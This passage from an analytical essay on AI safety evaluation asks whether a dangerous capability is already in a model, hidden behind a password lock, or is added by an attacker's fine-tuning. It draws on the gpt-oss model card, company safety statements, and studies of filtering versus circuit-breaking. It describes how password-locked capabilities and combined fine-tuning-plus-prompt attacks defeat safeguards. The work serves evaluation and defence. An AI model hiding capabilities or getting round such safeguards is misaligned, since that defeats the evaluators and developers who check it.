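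A company can skip independent outside evaluation for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than an accepted older model on quick benchmarks. The company must also know of no difference that could foreseeably make the new model materially riskier, and have no other reasonable grounds for concern. If N were the accepted model, L, P and N would all meet the benchmark condition. The other conditions should exclude L, because its developers know about the lock, but they would exclude P only if somebody had looked for the preparation.

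OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability. For biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that before the release, the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology and chemistry or in computer security, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High even after worst-case fine-tuning. On the second question, the company found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

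Both questions are about what people could achieve with the model, not whether it had the capability before the training. The comparison with other open models is also uneven, because Wallace and colleagues gave the malicious training only to gpt-oss and so underestimated what the others could do. They did err on the side of caution about the attacker's expertise, since assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have.

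O'Brien and colleagues quote 2025 statements from two other companies that address different questions. Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution against a capability the model might already have, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain weapons. Google DeepMind warned about further training, writing that revisions to Gemini 2.5 Pro in the next few months could bring it to a critical level.

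| Work | Does the model already have the capability? | What would it take to add it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Partly, by removing refusals | Tests one well-funded attacker, whose training both elicits and teaches |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Tests whether filtering kept the knowledge out | Tests fine-tuning on up to about 300 million tokens |
| Snell and colleagues | Leaves this open | Predicts when further pretraining will be enough |
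| EU Code, safety chapter | Yes, through its rules on elicitation | Partly, through safety margins, forecasts and retesting |
| OpenAI's model card | No | Asks whether attackers could reach a set level |

### Does it matter whether the capability was already there?

One could accept all of this and still object that the distinction makes no practical difference. A criminal who ends up with a working model doesn't care whether his training revealed a skill or created it. If somebody with 300 sentences can get good answers from both L and P, the evaluator knows what she needs to know, and calling one capability latent and the other new adds nothing. Wallace and colleagues set a budget, trained as hard as they could and compared the results, and OpenAI used those results in deciding to release the model. How hard it is to make a model do a task can also be a better guide to danger than whether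 the model already has the capability, as when P needs 15 bits and nobody can find L's password.

The objection would be right if the evaluator were making one decision about one budget and had tried every method the attacker might use. But she can never try them all, and she often has to judge budgets she hasn't tested. What she should expect at those budgets depends on which case she is dealing with.

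The cases differ first in warning time. If somebody posts the password, L's capability could go from out of everyone's reach to available to anyone within a day. No password could do this for P, because somebody must first collect sentences with the right endings and train P on them, which takes time and may attract notice. This protection lasts only until the first person succeeds, because that person could put the trained parameters online for anyone to use.

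They also differ in who can act, because anyone teaching a capability usually faces the higher information barrier that Donoway and colleagues describe. *Bits That Count* suggests using EDL to find which capabilities of deployed models would be easiest to unlock. Because of exceptions like the 15-bit P, the evaluator has to measure the barrier instead of assuming it is high.

The strongest reason to test for each case separately is that different safeguards work for each. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and circuit-broken models did comparably well at keeping biology scores down when the researchers could only send prompts. A test of current performance would have missed how they differed. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles restored the suppressed knowledge in the circuit-broken models but didn't help the filtered models. A research summary in the prompt helped the filtered models, while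 circuit-breaking made it harder for a model to use the summary. A developer would therefore have reason to choose filtering if worried about customers who fine-tune, and circuit-breaking if worried about search tools.

The two safeguards together protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But every defence failed when the attack combined fine-tuning the model on the subject with putting the relevant text in its prompt. Against an attacker who can do both, it matters much less whether the developer hid the knowledge or left it out.
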